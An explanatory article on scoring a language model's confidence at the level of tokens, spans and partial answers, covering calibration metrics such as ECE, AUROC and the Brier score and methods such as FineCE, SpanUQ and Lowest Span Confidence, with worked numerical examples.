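# Scoring a language model's confidence while it writes: tokens, spans, and revision by later text

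## From one score per answer to a score at every stage

Confidence estimation for a language model means giving a piece of the model's text a score between 0 and 1 that should track how likely the text is to be correct. A person or program can then decide what to use as it stands and what to check first. The simplest method gives each finished answer one score. Newer work, most of it from 2025 and 2026, computes scores at many points in the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing.

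### Tokens, prefixes, continuations and spans

A large language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. A sampling procedure then picks one token and appends it, and this repeats until the answer ends. *Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes this as drawing each token tᵢ from a distribution P(· | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), where x is the question. The model therefore picks each token without access to later text, and that token becomes input to every later step, so a wrong figure in the second line is part of the input for the third.

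A prefix is the question plus the part of the answer written so far. Prefixes range from the question alone to the question with its complete answer. A continuation is a completion of the answer that the model samples from a given prefix. Because sampling is random at every token, one prefix can lead to many different continuations, some correct and some not.

A small piece of school arithmetic shows what this means for confidence. A vehicle covers 12 miles on Monday, 18 on Tuesday and 21 on Wednesday, and the question asks for the daily average: 51/3 = 17. Han and colleagues use it to show the kinds of scored text that go into FineCE, their method, which trains a scorer on sampled continuations. The question alone carries a confidence of 0.7. The question followed by the fragment "The total number of miles driven is" carries 0.9, and the question with the full working, down to 17 miles,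 carries 1.0. Each number stands for the chance that the model, going on from that text, gives the correct final answer. The fragment contains no arithmetic yet, but it commits the model to adding up the miles first, which presumably closes off some ways of going wrong. (The example illustrates a data format, so the three values are no measure of how well the method works.)

A span is a contiguous piece of text, such as a few words or a single date, that makes one statement that can be assessed. The first example in *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." Curie won the physics prize in 1903. The paper's method, SpanUQ, uses the model's internal activations to compute an uncertainty score for each span: 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901". Subtracting these scores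 from 1 gives confidences of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.19.

### Where a single score falls short

The same figure gives the whole Curie sentence an uncertainty of 0.52. A reader who sees only that number knows that something may be wrong but can't tell whether to check the nationality, the prize or the date. Scoring single tokens doesn't solve this. In the example, "was" and "a" get low uncertainties that carry no information, since neither word asserts anything, and "physicist" gets a middling one, although it is correct, because other words would also have fit easily. Zhang and colleagues argue from this that the span is the natural unit, which is convincing for factual prose. It is less obvious what the spans of a derivation should be, since a line can be true but useless for the solution.

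A score for the finished answer comes only after the model has written everything, including whatever it built on an early mistake. This delay matters little when the problem is adding three numbers, but in an answer of several thousand tokens, a warning in the second paragraph could save most of the computation or let the system go back and try another route. Han and colleagues give this as a main reason for scoring during generation. They add that a high score at the end doesn't guarantee that the steps in between are correct. In the mileage problem, for example, a solution could wrongly add the miles up to 50 and still reach the right answer by rounding 50/3 to 17.

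Before 2025, most work on language models' confidence scored either the question alone or the finished answer. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to their answers did not match how often the answers were correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, distinguished P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, from P(True), the probability that a particular finished answer is correct. They trained P(IK) only on the last token of each complete question, yet it rose when they added hints towards the solution of a mathematical word problem, an early sign that such a score can respond to half-finished work. Other researchers trained models to decline questions they were likely to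 get wrong. By the time Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) published *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, methods also included asking a model to state its confidence in words and measuring how far several sampled answers agree. At least two methods from 2024 scored single steps within an answer, and Han and colleagues compare FineCE with them.

### Calibration and discrimination

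A single score of 0.7 on the mileage question cannot be right or wrong, because the model either reaches 17 or does not. Scores can be judged on two properties, but only with many scores and a record of which texts were correct.

Calibration is agreement between the stated confidence and the observed frequency of correct answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, for every p between 0 and 1, a prediction with score p should have probability p of being correct. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct texts above incorrect ones, whatever the actual values. Geng and colleagues call calibrated scores absolute and discriminating scores relative.

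Which property matters depends on the use. An editor who can check only ten of two hundred spans needs a good ranking to find the ten most doubtful. A rule such as "stop writing when the chance of success falls below 0.3" works as intended only if a score of 0.3 means success three times in ten.

The three usual measures are easiest to follow with a small invented example. Suppose six answers have scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the first, second and fifth are correct.

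Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on miscalibration. Scores vary continuously, so there are rarely enough cases with exactly the same score to compute a frequency, and the procedure groups neighbouring scores into bins. In each bin one takes the mean confidence and the share of correct answers, and then averages the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

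With two bins divided at 0.5, the upper bin holds four answers with mean confidence 0.85. Half are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.35. The lower bin holds two answers with mean confidence 0.3, and half are correct, so the gap is 0.2. The ECE is (4 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.2)/6 = 0.30, where 0 would be perfect. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

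The choice of bins is a convention, but it affects the result. The six answers above would have an ECE of 0.17 with a single bin and 0.35 with three bins of two answers each. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) used ten bins. Kadavath and colleagues also use ten but put the same number of predictions in each. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for a stated confidence of exactly 1.

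The absolute value in the formula also removes the direction of the error. In the example, the upper bin is overconfident and the lower one underconfident, and both add to the total. Michael and colleagues therefore report overconfidence separately, as mean confidence minus accuracy. In their study of eleven models from 2024 and 2025, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, but the gap varied widely between tests. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, while the true probability from life tables was 9.6%. On easy tests, most of the models were underconfident.

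AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of correct answers scoring above it against the share of incorrect answers scoring above it. The area has a simpler reading: it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) accordingly computes it by counting pairs:

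AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (number correct × number incorrect)

Pairing each of the three correct answers with each of the three incorrect ones gives 9 pairs. The correct answers at 0.95 and 0.9 score higher than all three incorrect ones, and the correct answer at 0.4 scores higher than only the incorrect one at 0.2. That is 7 pairs out of 9, or 0.78. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. A tie normally counts as half a pair.

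AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so any rescaling that keeps their order leaves it unchanged. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) choose it for that reason in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, since the confidence that models state in words is often off in scale even when it ranks answers usefully. However, AUROC doesn't show whether the scale is off.

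*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) uses two answers, one correct and one incorrect, to show that neither good calibration nor good ranking implies the other. If both answers get 0.5, calibration is perfect, because half of the answers scored 0.5 are correct, but AUROC is at chance. If the incorrect answer gets 0.9 and the correct one 0.99, the ranking is perfect, but the mean confidence is 0.945 when only half of the answers are correct.

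Real systems also show the second pattern. In a test on medical questions, *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found that a model named Microsoft-Decision-1 had a respectable AUROC of 0.811 but an ECE of 0.331. A clinician could use its probabilities to decide which answers to check first, but taking them at face value would be a mistake. A model named Laya failed more plainly in the same study. Its chosen answers had a mean probability of 0.716, but only 9.6% of them were correct.

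The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (scoreᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

Lower is better. The squared differences for the six answers are 0.0025, 0.01, 0.7225, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.04, which average to 0.27. Scoring every answer 0.5 would give an average of 0.25, the chance level that Kadavath and colleagues cite for two-way choices. So although these scores rank the answers fairly well, they do slightly worse on this measure than a constant 0.5, which carries no information. About three quarters of the total comes from the two wrong answers scored 0.85 and 0.7.

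Lamb and colleagues write the Brier score as a calibration term plus the variance of the outcomes, minus a term called resolution, which is large when the true chance of being correct varies widely from case to case. If every answer gets a confidence of 0.5 and half are correct, the variance accounts for the whole score of 0.25. Their two-answer example shows how much miscalibration can raise the score. When the wrong answer gets 0.9 and the correct one gets 0.99, the ranking is perfect but the Brier score is about 0.41, compared with 0.25 when both get 0.5 and can't be ranked.

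ECE, AUROC and the Brier score all need a label, correct or incorrect, for each item scored. A finished answer to the mileage question can be labeled by comparing it with 17. To label the span "1901", somebody has to look up the date. The fragment "The total number of miles driven is" makes no claim yet, so its label has to come from what the model writes next.

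## What a confidence score in the middle of a text can measure

A confidence score of 0.9 halfway through an answer could mean at least three things: the model gave the latest word a probability of 0.9, the latest statement has a 90% chance of being true, or 90% of answers that begin this way end correctly. Researchers call all three confidence, although their values can differ widely at the same point in a text.

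### Token probability, span truth and success probability

The token probability, P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), is the probability the model gives to token tᵢ after the question x and the tokens already written. It is exact and requires no extra computation, because the model already computes it to choose the token. But it measures only how likely that token is to come next. After "Curie won the Nobel Prize in", the token "1901" shares the probability with "1903", which contradicts it, and also with "Physics", which doesn't.

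The probability that a span is true can be written P(c is true | x, text so far), where c is the statement that the span makes. Whether Curie won in 1901 is already settled, so this probability depends on the information available to whoever assigns it. A fully informed judge would use only 0 and 1, but a scorer with less information can give values in between and still be calibrated. Statements can also depend on each other, as "so the daily average is 17" depends on a total of 51. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) therefore treats a claim's score as its chance of being correct given that all earlier claims are correct. Under this definition, three claims scored 0.9 have a joint chance of 0.9³, or about 0.73, if later scores give no further information about earlier claims.

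The success probability is the one that FineCE targets. Han and colleagues define the confidence of a text s as

Conf_s = p(y = Ȳ | s, M)

where M is the model, y the answer it ends with and Ȳ the correct answer. They distinguish three cases by what s contains:

- Question only: s = x.
- Question with partial answer: s = (x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).
- Question with full answer: s = (x, y).

In the mileage problem, the question alone, a partial answer and the full answer had confidences of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. For the first two, the uncertainty lies in text that the model has yet to write, and the share of sampled continuations that reach a correct answer is an estimate of the success probability. A full answer leaves nothing to sample, so Han and colleagues label it 1.0 if it matches the reference and 0.0 if it doesn't. A value of 0.7 can therefore be the true success probability of a prefix, but for a finished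 answer, as for a span, it can only reflect the scorer's incomplete information. Using a single formula for all three texts is convenient for training, but it makes this difference in meaning easy to miss.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call the success probability the potential of a prefix and estimate it from 128 continuations. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, estimate p(a), the probability that a continuation from the prefix ends in a, for every possible answer a. The success probability is then p(a*), where a* is the correct answer. They use 16 continuations per prefix, which gives a standard error of 0.125 when the true value is 0.5, compared with 0.044 for 128 continuations. Small changes in the estimate from one prefix to the next may therefore be noise. The estimate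 also depends on the sampling settings. For example, a higher temperature makes the model's choices more random, which changes how often each continuation comes up.

### Cases that separate the three

The table shows how each quantity behaves in five situations. The span truth column gives the value that a fully informed judge would assign to the statement in question.

| Situation | Token probability | Span truth | Success probability |
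|---|---|---|---|
| True statement in unusual wording | Low at the unusual words | High | About the same as with ordinary wording |
| False step that doesn't affect the answer | High or low | Low | High |
| False steps, then a lucky guess | High or low | Low | Low until the answer appears |
| Early error, later corrected | High or low | Low | Lower after the error, high after the correction |
| Falsehood repeated in every sample | High | Low | Low if the answer depends on it |

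Suppose a solution to the mileage problem says "Pooled, the three days come to 51 miles." The model might give "Pooled" a probability of one in a thousand, yet the sum is right and 17 is no harder to reach. Methods that count how often a statement recurs across samples can also give correct statements low scores. *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 true statements with low scores from such a count. In 11% of them, the samples expressed the same fact in different forms. Another 9% involved relations with several correct values, such as a city's neighbours. In 27%, the samples were split between plausible candidates, so the low score reflected real uncertainty.

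A model can make a false statement partway through a text and still reach the correct answer. One of the questions in that study is whether Quentin Tarantino or Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award first. In the paper's example, a model dates Kurosawa's first award to 1980, for *Kagemusha*, but the reference date is 1951. The reference date for Tarantino is 1994, so any earlier date for Kurosawa leads to the correct answer, and the success probability after the false date should be close to 1. A high score here is correct, but it isn't evidence that the date is right.

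In other cases the reasoning contributes nothing and the answer is right by luck. Bachmann and colleagues tracked the success probability through correct solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In some solutions, it stayed near zero almost to the end and then jumped. When they read these solutions, they found that the model had usually guessed, and sometimes it wrote that it was guessing. These late jumps occurred in 20% of the correct solutions by Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and in none of those by the much larger Qwen3-32B.

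A success probability depends on how often the model corrects its own errors. If a solution says "12 + 18 + 21 = 50", that statement stays false whatever follows. But if the model corrects the mistake and finishes correctly in six of ten continuations, the success probability after "50" is about 0.6. It rises towards 1 once the text contains the corrected total. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues name such paths according to which answer is the most probable at each point. In a rescue, the correct answer doesn't lead at the start but leads at the end. In a detour success, it loses the lead temporarily, and in an escape, it starts in the lead and loses it for good. In Bachmann and colleagues' data, success probability dropped sharply during 5% to 41% of correct solutions, depending on the model.

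Falsehoods that a model repeats in every sample are the hardest case for any sampling-based method. Ishii and colleagues looked at 90 false statements that had appeared in all ten samples. In 49% of them, the model gave a number close to the true one, such as 1873 instead of 1871. In 38%, it confused people, companies or places with similar names or of the same kind. Another 10% repeated a detail from the question. For example, when asked which of two cities has the azalea as its flower, a model would say that one of them does. The ten samples give no sign that these statements are doubtful. SpanUQ has the same limit because its training labels come from consistency between samples.

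### Right answers with false evidence

Ishii and colleagues mainly study answers like the one about Kurosawa, which are correct but have false support. They call these answers spuriously correct. Earlier work found them in 31% of cases on JEMHopQA, a set of Japanese questions that each require two or three facts.

The study had models write their evidence as triplets of subject, relation and object, for example (Tokyo Tower, height, 333 m), before giving their final answer. It used 1,000 questions from JEMHopQA and 300 English questions from a similar dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, both of which include reference triplets. GPT-4.1 compared the models' triplets and answers with the references. In a manual check of 300 samples, its judgments agreed with human ones 93% to 100% of the time.

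Of the five ways of getting a score that the study compared, counting was the most consistent across models. The procedure draws ten samples and selects the set of triplets that occurs most often. Each triplet's score is the share of the ten samples that contain it. To detect spuriously correct answers, Ishii and colleagues took the lowest triplet score in each answer, because a single false triplet is enough to spoil the evidence. The AUROC values on the Japanese questions were:

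| Model | Lowest triplet score | Score of the answer | One score for the whole reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The answer scores are poor at detecting false evidence, and better calibration couldn't fix this. A perfect score for answer correctness would be 1 for every correct answer, so it couldn't distinguish correct answers with sound evidence from those with false evidence. Detecting false evidence requires a score that estimates whether the evidence is sound.

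The comparison between answers and triplets is also fair, since both scores come from counting over the same samples. The model stated its score for the whole reasoning in words, so the gap between that score and the triplet score reflects both the size of the scored unit and the scoring method. Ishii and colleagues repeated the test with stated numbers throughout, and triplets still beat answers. On the English questions, the advantage over answer scores was between 0.10 and 0.26.

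The figure of 0.84 is the best of three results, and the other two are moderate. The method also needs ten complete answers before it can score anything, and it only applies where reasoning can be split into short facts. Still, Phi-4's spuriously correct answers clearly cluster where the answer scores above 0.8 and the evidence scores below 0.3.

### Agreement among samples

Han and colleagues reject self-consistency as a measure of confidence. They use the term for scoring an answer by the share of samples that give it. In their counterexample, a model answers "1 + 1 = ?" with 3 in eight of ten samples. Self-consistency gives this false answer a confidence of 0.8 because it measures how strongly the model prefers an answer, not how likely the answer is to be correct.

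In the notation of Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, agreement is the largest of the values p(a), and the success probability is p(a*), where a* is the correct answer. The two are equal when the most frequent answer is correct. When it's wrong, the success probability is at most 1 minus the agreement. So if the agreement is 0.8, the success probability is either 0.8 or at most 0.2, and we can't tell which from the samples alone.

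The argument is sound as a point about definitions, but it doesn't show that agreement is a bad estimate in practice. That depends on how often models behave like the one in the example, which is an empirical question. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a test that cuts off a finished solution partway and has the model write the rest again. The original answer comes back more often if it was correct. In Ishii and colleagues' study, counting gave triplet scores with an ECE between 0.096 and 0.190 on the Japanese questions, whereas the numbers Phi-4 stated in words had an ECE of about 0.5. Agreement is therefore evidence of correctness, but it fails where a model's errors are systematic.

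FineCE also starts from counts over samples, but its training procedure compares each sample with a reference answer. The trained scorer has no reference answer when it is in use, so it too has to infer correctness from the text. Unlike pure counting, it could give "1 + 1 = 3" a low score if it had learned that the model tends to fail on similar questions.

Han and colleagues' second reason for leaving self-consistency out of their comparison is that it needs many samples per question, while their other baselines need only one pass. But one of those baselines, semantic entropy, also uses several sampled answers, so they could have included self-consistency too. Without it, their results don't show how much a trained scorer adds to counting how many sampled answers agree.

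### Judging the text or predicting the model

Han and colleagues distinguish a confidence score from the output of a verifier, which doesn't depend on which model wrote the text. In their account, a confidence score does depend on the model, because different models have different chances of being correct on the same input.

The chance of success from a given prefix depends on which model continues it. If a strong model succeeds nine times in ten and a weak one three times in ten, any score computed from the text alone is wrong for at least one of them. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in process reward models, which rate partial solutions step by step. Their input includes the question and the steps, but not the identity of the model that will continue. Their scores were often higher than the success rates measured from sampled continuations,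 especially for weaker models and for harder problems unlike those in their training data. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) measures this bias with a variant of the Brier score that penalizes only predictions above the observed success rate.

A success probability depends on the text, the model that continues it, and the conditions of use. Bachmann and colleagues gave weak models the opening part of stronger models' solutions, and as little as 20% of a solution substantially improved results on problems that the weak model had been unable to solve. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports that the value of such a partial solution varies with the receiving model's competence and with whether that model may continue reasoning or must answer at once.

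How much this matters for a trained scorer depends on how different the models are. Han and colleagues trained FineCE with data sampled from another model. Swapping data between two sizes of Llama 2 made little difference. Swapping between Qwen2-7B and Llama2-7B clearly worsened calibration on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but had a small effect on CommonsenseQA. They suggest the reason is the large gap between the two models' accuracy on GSM8K. That would fit the definition, since models with similar success rates should need similar scores. The result also weakens the paper's opening claim that taking confidence scores from other models is impractical.

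For a finished answer, a confidence score and a verifier of answer correctness have the same target. Whether a worked solution that ends in 17 is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it, and Han and colleagues label it using only the reference answer. Knowing who wrote it can still help a scorer, for example if the scorer has learned that a certain model usually fails on that kind of problem, but this no longer changes what the right score is.

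### Why true success probabilities form a martingale

Success probabilities at successive points in one answer all concern the same event, that the final answer is correct. They are therefore related in a way that token probabilities are not, since each token probability concerns a different token.

Let Y be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and let Hₜ be the question and all text up to position t. The success probability is qₜ = P(Y = 1 | Hₜ), which is also the expected value of Y given Hₜ. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, who study models that carry out tasks over many steps, note that this sequence is a martingale:

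E[qₜ₊₁ | Hₜ] = qₜ

The current value equals the average of the possible next values, weighted by how likely the model is to write each next piece of text.

Suppose a prefix has a success probability of 0.6, so that 60 of 100 continuations end correctly. In 80 of the continuations, the next step is good and raises the probability to 0.7. In the other 20, it is bad and lowers the probability to 0.2. The good steps lead to 56 correct answers and the bad ones to 4, so the average is still 0.6, even though the value has changed on every path. A fall in success probability is therefore not unusual. It shows that the earlier value was too high only if one could have predicted the fall from the text so far.

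Bachmann and colleagues prove that, among answers that end correctly, the average success probability never decreases from one token to the next. In the same 100 continuations, the average rises among the correct ones even though it stays at 0.6 over all 100. That rise comes from selecting continuations by how they end. Of the 60 correct ones, 56 went through the good step and 4 through the bad one, so their average after the step is (56 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.2)/60, or about 0.67. For the 40 incorrect ones, it is (24 × 0.7 + 16 × 0.2)/40 = 0.5.

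Bachmann and colleagues' theorem concerns an average, so the success probability can also fall during a single correct solution. In their AIME test, it rose without notable setbacks in only 15% to 45% of correct solutions, depending on the model. Such erratic curves are consistent with the theorem, although Bachmann and colleagues describe them as going against it.

The success probability is a martingale only if the next piece of text comes from the process it refers to. A hint from a stronger model can raise it on average. So can a search procedure that Bachmann and colleagues tried, in which the model writes several candidates for the next passage and the procedure keeps the one with the highest success probability. With this procedure, the success probability rises almost steadily. If the process were defined to include the selection, the probability would start higher and would again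 be a martingale.

A scorer's estimates don't automatically have this property, and some tests of scorers check for violations of it. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same requirement to a model's own beliefs, which should not shift systematically as the model adds its own answers to the context. For the true values, the equation also means that averaging the success probability over several sampled next passages gives an estimate of the current success probability.

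## Scores computed from the model's own token probabilities

A confidence score built from token probabilities needs no labeled data and often no extra computation. It doesn't require access to the model's internal activations either, since some commercial providers return token probabilities with the text. However, it is difficult to infer from the likelihood of the next word whether a statement is true or a solution will succeed.

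### Negative log-likelihood and entropy

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the token tᵢ is

NLLᵢ = −log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

It is 0 when the token had probability 1 and grows as the probability falls. The entropy at the same position is

Hᵢ = −Σᵥ P(v | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) log P(v | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is the average NLL of all the tokens that could come next, weighted by their probabilities. It depends on how widely the probability spreads, and the token that the sampler then picks makes no difference to it.

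Suppose that after "Marie Curie was a Polish" a model gives "physicist" a probability of 0.4, "scientist" 0.3, "chemist" 0.2 and "woman" 0.1. The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token. With natural logarithms, the NLL is 0.92 if the sampler picks "physicist" and 2.30 if it picks "woman". In both cases the entropy is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four equally likely words.

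All four words make a true statement, so the high entropy doesn't reflect doubt about Curie. Now suppose that after "won the Nobel Prize in" the model assigns probabilities of 0.45 to "1901", 0.3 to "Physics" and 0.25 to "1903". The false date "1901" has an NLL of 0.80, and the entropy is 1.07. Both values are lower than for "physicist", so an editor who checks the most uncertain words first would check the correct word before the false date. Token probabilities reflect both doubt about the facts and freedom in word choice, and neither formula can separate the two.

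Both quantities also depend on the sampling temperature. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, "physicist" would have a probability of 0.95, and the entropy would drop from 1.28 to 0.22. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects error detection in twelve models that answer questions about images. For short answers written at a temperature of 0.1, the highest token entropy in the answer detected errors with an AUROC of 0.62. When the models generated a second answer at a temperature of 1, only for scoring, the AUROC rose to 0.75. The best method in the comparison reached 0.76 but needed ten additional samples.

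The second pass writes its own text, however, and part of the signal comes from where that text departs from the first answer, so the score can't be attached to particular words of the answer the user sees. The score is also less accurate on longer answers, with an AUROC of 0.64 for single sentences and 0.57 for long descriptions. Seifi and colleagues attribute this drop to length, because one uncertain token in a long answer is only weak evidence that the whole answer is wrong.

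### Separating wording from fact

Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, propose claim-conditioned probability as a way to remove the doubt that concerns only wording. At each position, the method takes the most probable alternatives to the token that the model wrote and puts each of them in its place. A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another, then compares the two versions. Alternatives with the same meaning count in favour of the token and contradictory ones count against it. The rest would have begun a different kind of claim, so the method ignores them:

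CCPᵢ = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradictory meaning)]

The confidence in a whole claim is the product of the values for its tokens.

In the example, "Physics" doesn't contradict "1901", so it is excluded and the date scores 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25) = 0.64. If none of the alternatives to "physicist" counts as a contradiction, "physicist" scores 1, and the false date now comes first in the list of things to check. This ranking depends on which alternatives the second model classifies as contradictions. If it counts "chemist" as contradicting "physicist" but excludes the other two alternatives, "physicist" scores 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, hardly more than the date, although Curie was both. The false date would also score close to 1 if the language model had put nearly all its probability on "1901", because the method removes irrelevant alternatives but can't add uncertainty that is missing from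 the model's distribution.

### Combining the tokens of a span

Most statements take several tokens, so a span score needs a rule for combining n token probabilities p₁ … pₙ. The simplest candidate is their product, which is the probability of the whole piece of text, but it shrinks with length: a hundred tokens at 0.99 each have a product of 0.37. Three other rules are common:

- Mean: (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n
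- Minimum: the smallest of p₁ … pₙ
- Length-normalized product: (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The length-normalized product equals e raised to the power of minus the average NLL. Its inverse is the perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The three rules can disagree considerably, as invented probabilities show:

| Rule | 0.95, 0.10, 0.95 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 97 tokens at 0.99, three at 0.30 |
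|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Length-normalized product | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.96 |

The first column could be a correct phrase with one unusual word, and the second a date or name with doubtful tokens throughout. The minimum is far lower for the first, the mean is lower for the second, and the length-normalized product is the same for both. In the third column, a doubtful passage of three tokens barely lowers the mean or the length-normalized product. The minimum is low, but it would be just as low if only one of the three tokens were doubtful. A long text also has more chances to contain an unusual word, so its minimum tends to be lower even when everything in it is correct.

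### Lowest Span Confidence

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, look for a compromise between these rules. They expect false content to take up several neighbouring tokens, as a wrong name or date does, and an unusual but correct word to stand alone. The method, in its version of January 2026, has four steps:

1. Record the probability of each token as the model writes the answer.
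2. Slide a window of three tokens along the answer, one token at a time.
3. Take the mean of the three probabilities in each window.
4. Use the lowest of these means as the score of the answer.

If an answer's tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.95, 0.2, 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.45, the six windows of three consecutive tokens have means of 0.68, 0.70, 0.68, 0.78, 0.60 and 0.45. The answer's score is the lowest mean, 0.45, which comes from the last three tokens. Using the minimum token probability instead would give a score of 0.2, from the isolated low value at the third token.

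Qiao and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions with short answers. They counted an answer as correct if it was close enough to a reference answer, measured once by shared wording and once by similarity of meaning. These are the AUROC values for Llama-2-7B under the second criterion, next to perplexity and to EigenScore, which compares the model's internal activations across several sampled answers:

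| Questions | Perplexity | EigenScore | Lowest Span Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.748 |
| TriviaQA | 0.825 | 0.733 | 0.833 |
| SQuAD | 0.406 | 0.675 | 0.699 |
| CoQA | 0.479 | 0.713 | 0.677 |

Across four models, the method had the highest AUROC in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set, using only one answer per question. Its advantage over perplexity ranged from negligible on TriviaQA to very large on SQuAD, where perplexity was worse than chance. Windows of two or three tokens usually worked best. In windows longer than four tokens, nearby high-confidence tokens began to mask the low-confidence passage.

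A later version of the paper replaces the three tokens with two neighbouring whole words, and its additional tests make the benefit of windows less clear. On short answers, averaged over 16 combinations of models and question sets, word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.752 for the minimum token probability and 0.807 for the lowest single word. The gain therefore came from scoring whole words, and averaging over neighbours added nothing. Averaging did help on longer texts from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked unsupported passages. Word pairs reached 0.587 there, compared with 0.375 for single words and 0.671 for the lowest mean over a whole sentence.

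The marked passages in RAGTruth also show whether a score locates unsupported content, which matters more for scoring spans than the score of the whole answer. In 411 responses with unsupported content, the lowest-scoring word pair overlapped a marked passage 14.3% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the lowest-scoring token. This is a large relative improvement, but an editor who checked the lowest-scoring pair first would still usually look in the wrong place.

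The later version gives an example of an unsupported response that the method catches and one that it can't. The first states that France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War, when the source passages report that India opposed American involvement. The pair "opposed Indian" scored lowest, and the response ranked among the riskiest 0.1%, although its perplexity was unremarkable. The second gives confident instructions, found nowhere in its sources, for baking hard-boiled eggs, and the method ranked it among the safest 1%. At a threshold that falsely flags 10% of the sound responses, the method caught 9.4% of the unsupported responses with low perplexity, about as many as random flagging would catch.

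Answer length still affects the word-pair score. With a threshold that caught 80% of the wrong answers, the score flagged 30% of the correct answers in the shortest quarter and 71% in the longest. A fixed threshold is therefore risky when answers vary in length.

### Right and wrong solutions drift apart

A score can also use everything written so far in a mathematical solution. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) plots the running mean of the token probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to GSM8K problems. The curves for correct and incorrect solutions coincide at first, probably because many solutions open with similar phrases. The mean then tends to rise in correct solutions and fall in incorrect ones. Small differences in probability can add up to this gap even if no single token stands out.

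Each curve is an average over solutions that ended the same way. The curves show that the probabilities contain a signal, but individual solutions from different groups can overlap a great deal even when the group averages differ clearly.

The same study compared scores from the whole solution with scores from only the tokens of the final answer. It used five open models and three sets of problems: GSM8K, the harder GSMHard, and SVAMP, which consists of short arithmetic stories. The table gives the ECE in four of the fifteen combinations, where "product" means the length-normalized product:

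| Model and problems | Accuracy | Whole solution, mean | Whole solution, product | Final answer, mean | Final answer, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.615 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SVAMP | 0.820 | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

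Ma and colleagues report that whole-solution scores had the lower ECE in every combination, although some confidence intervals overlap. The overall pattern is clear, but in the last row the product over the whole solution did slightly worse than the product over the answer.

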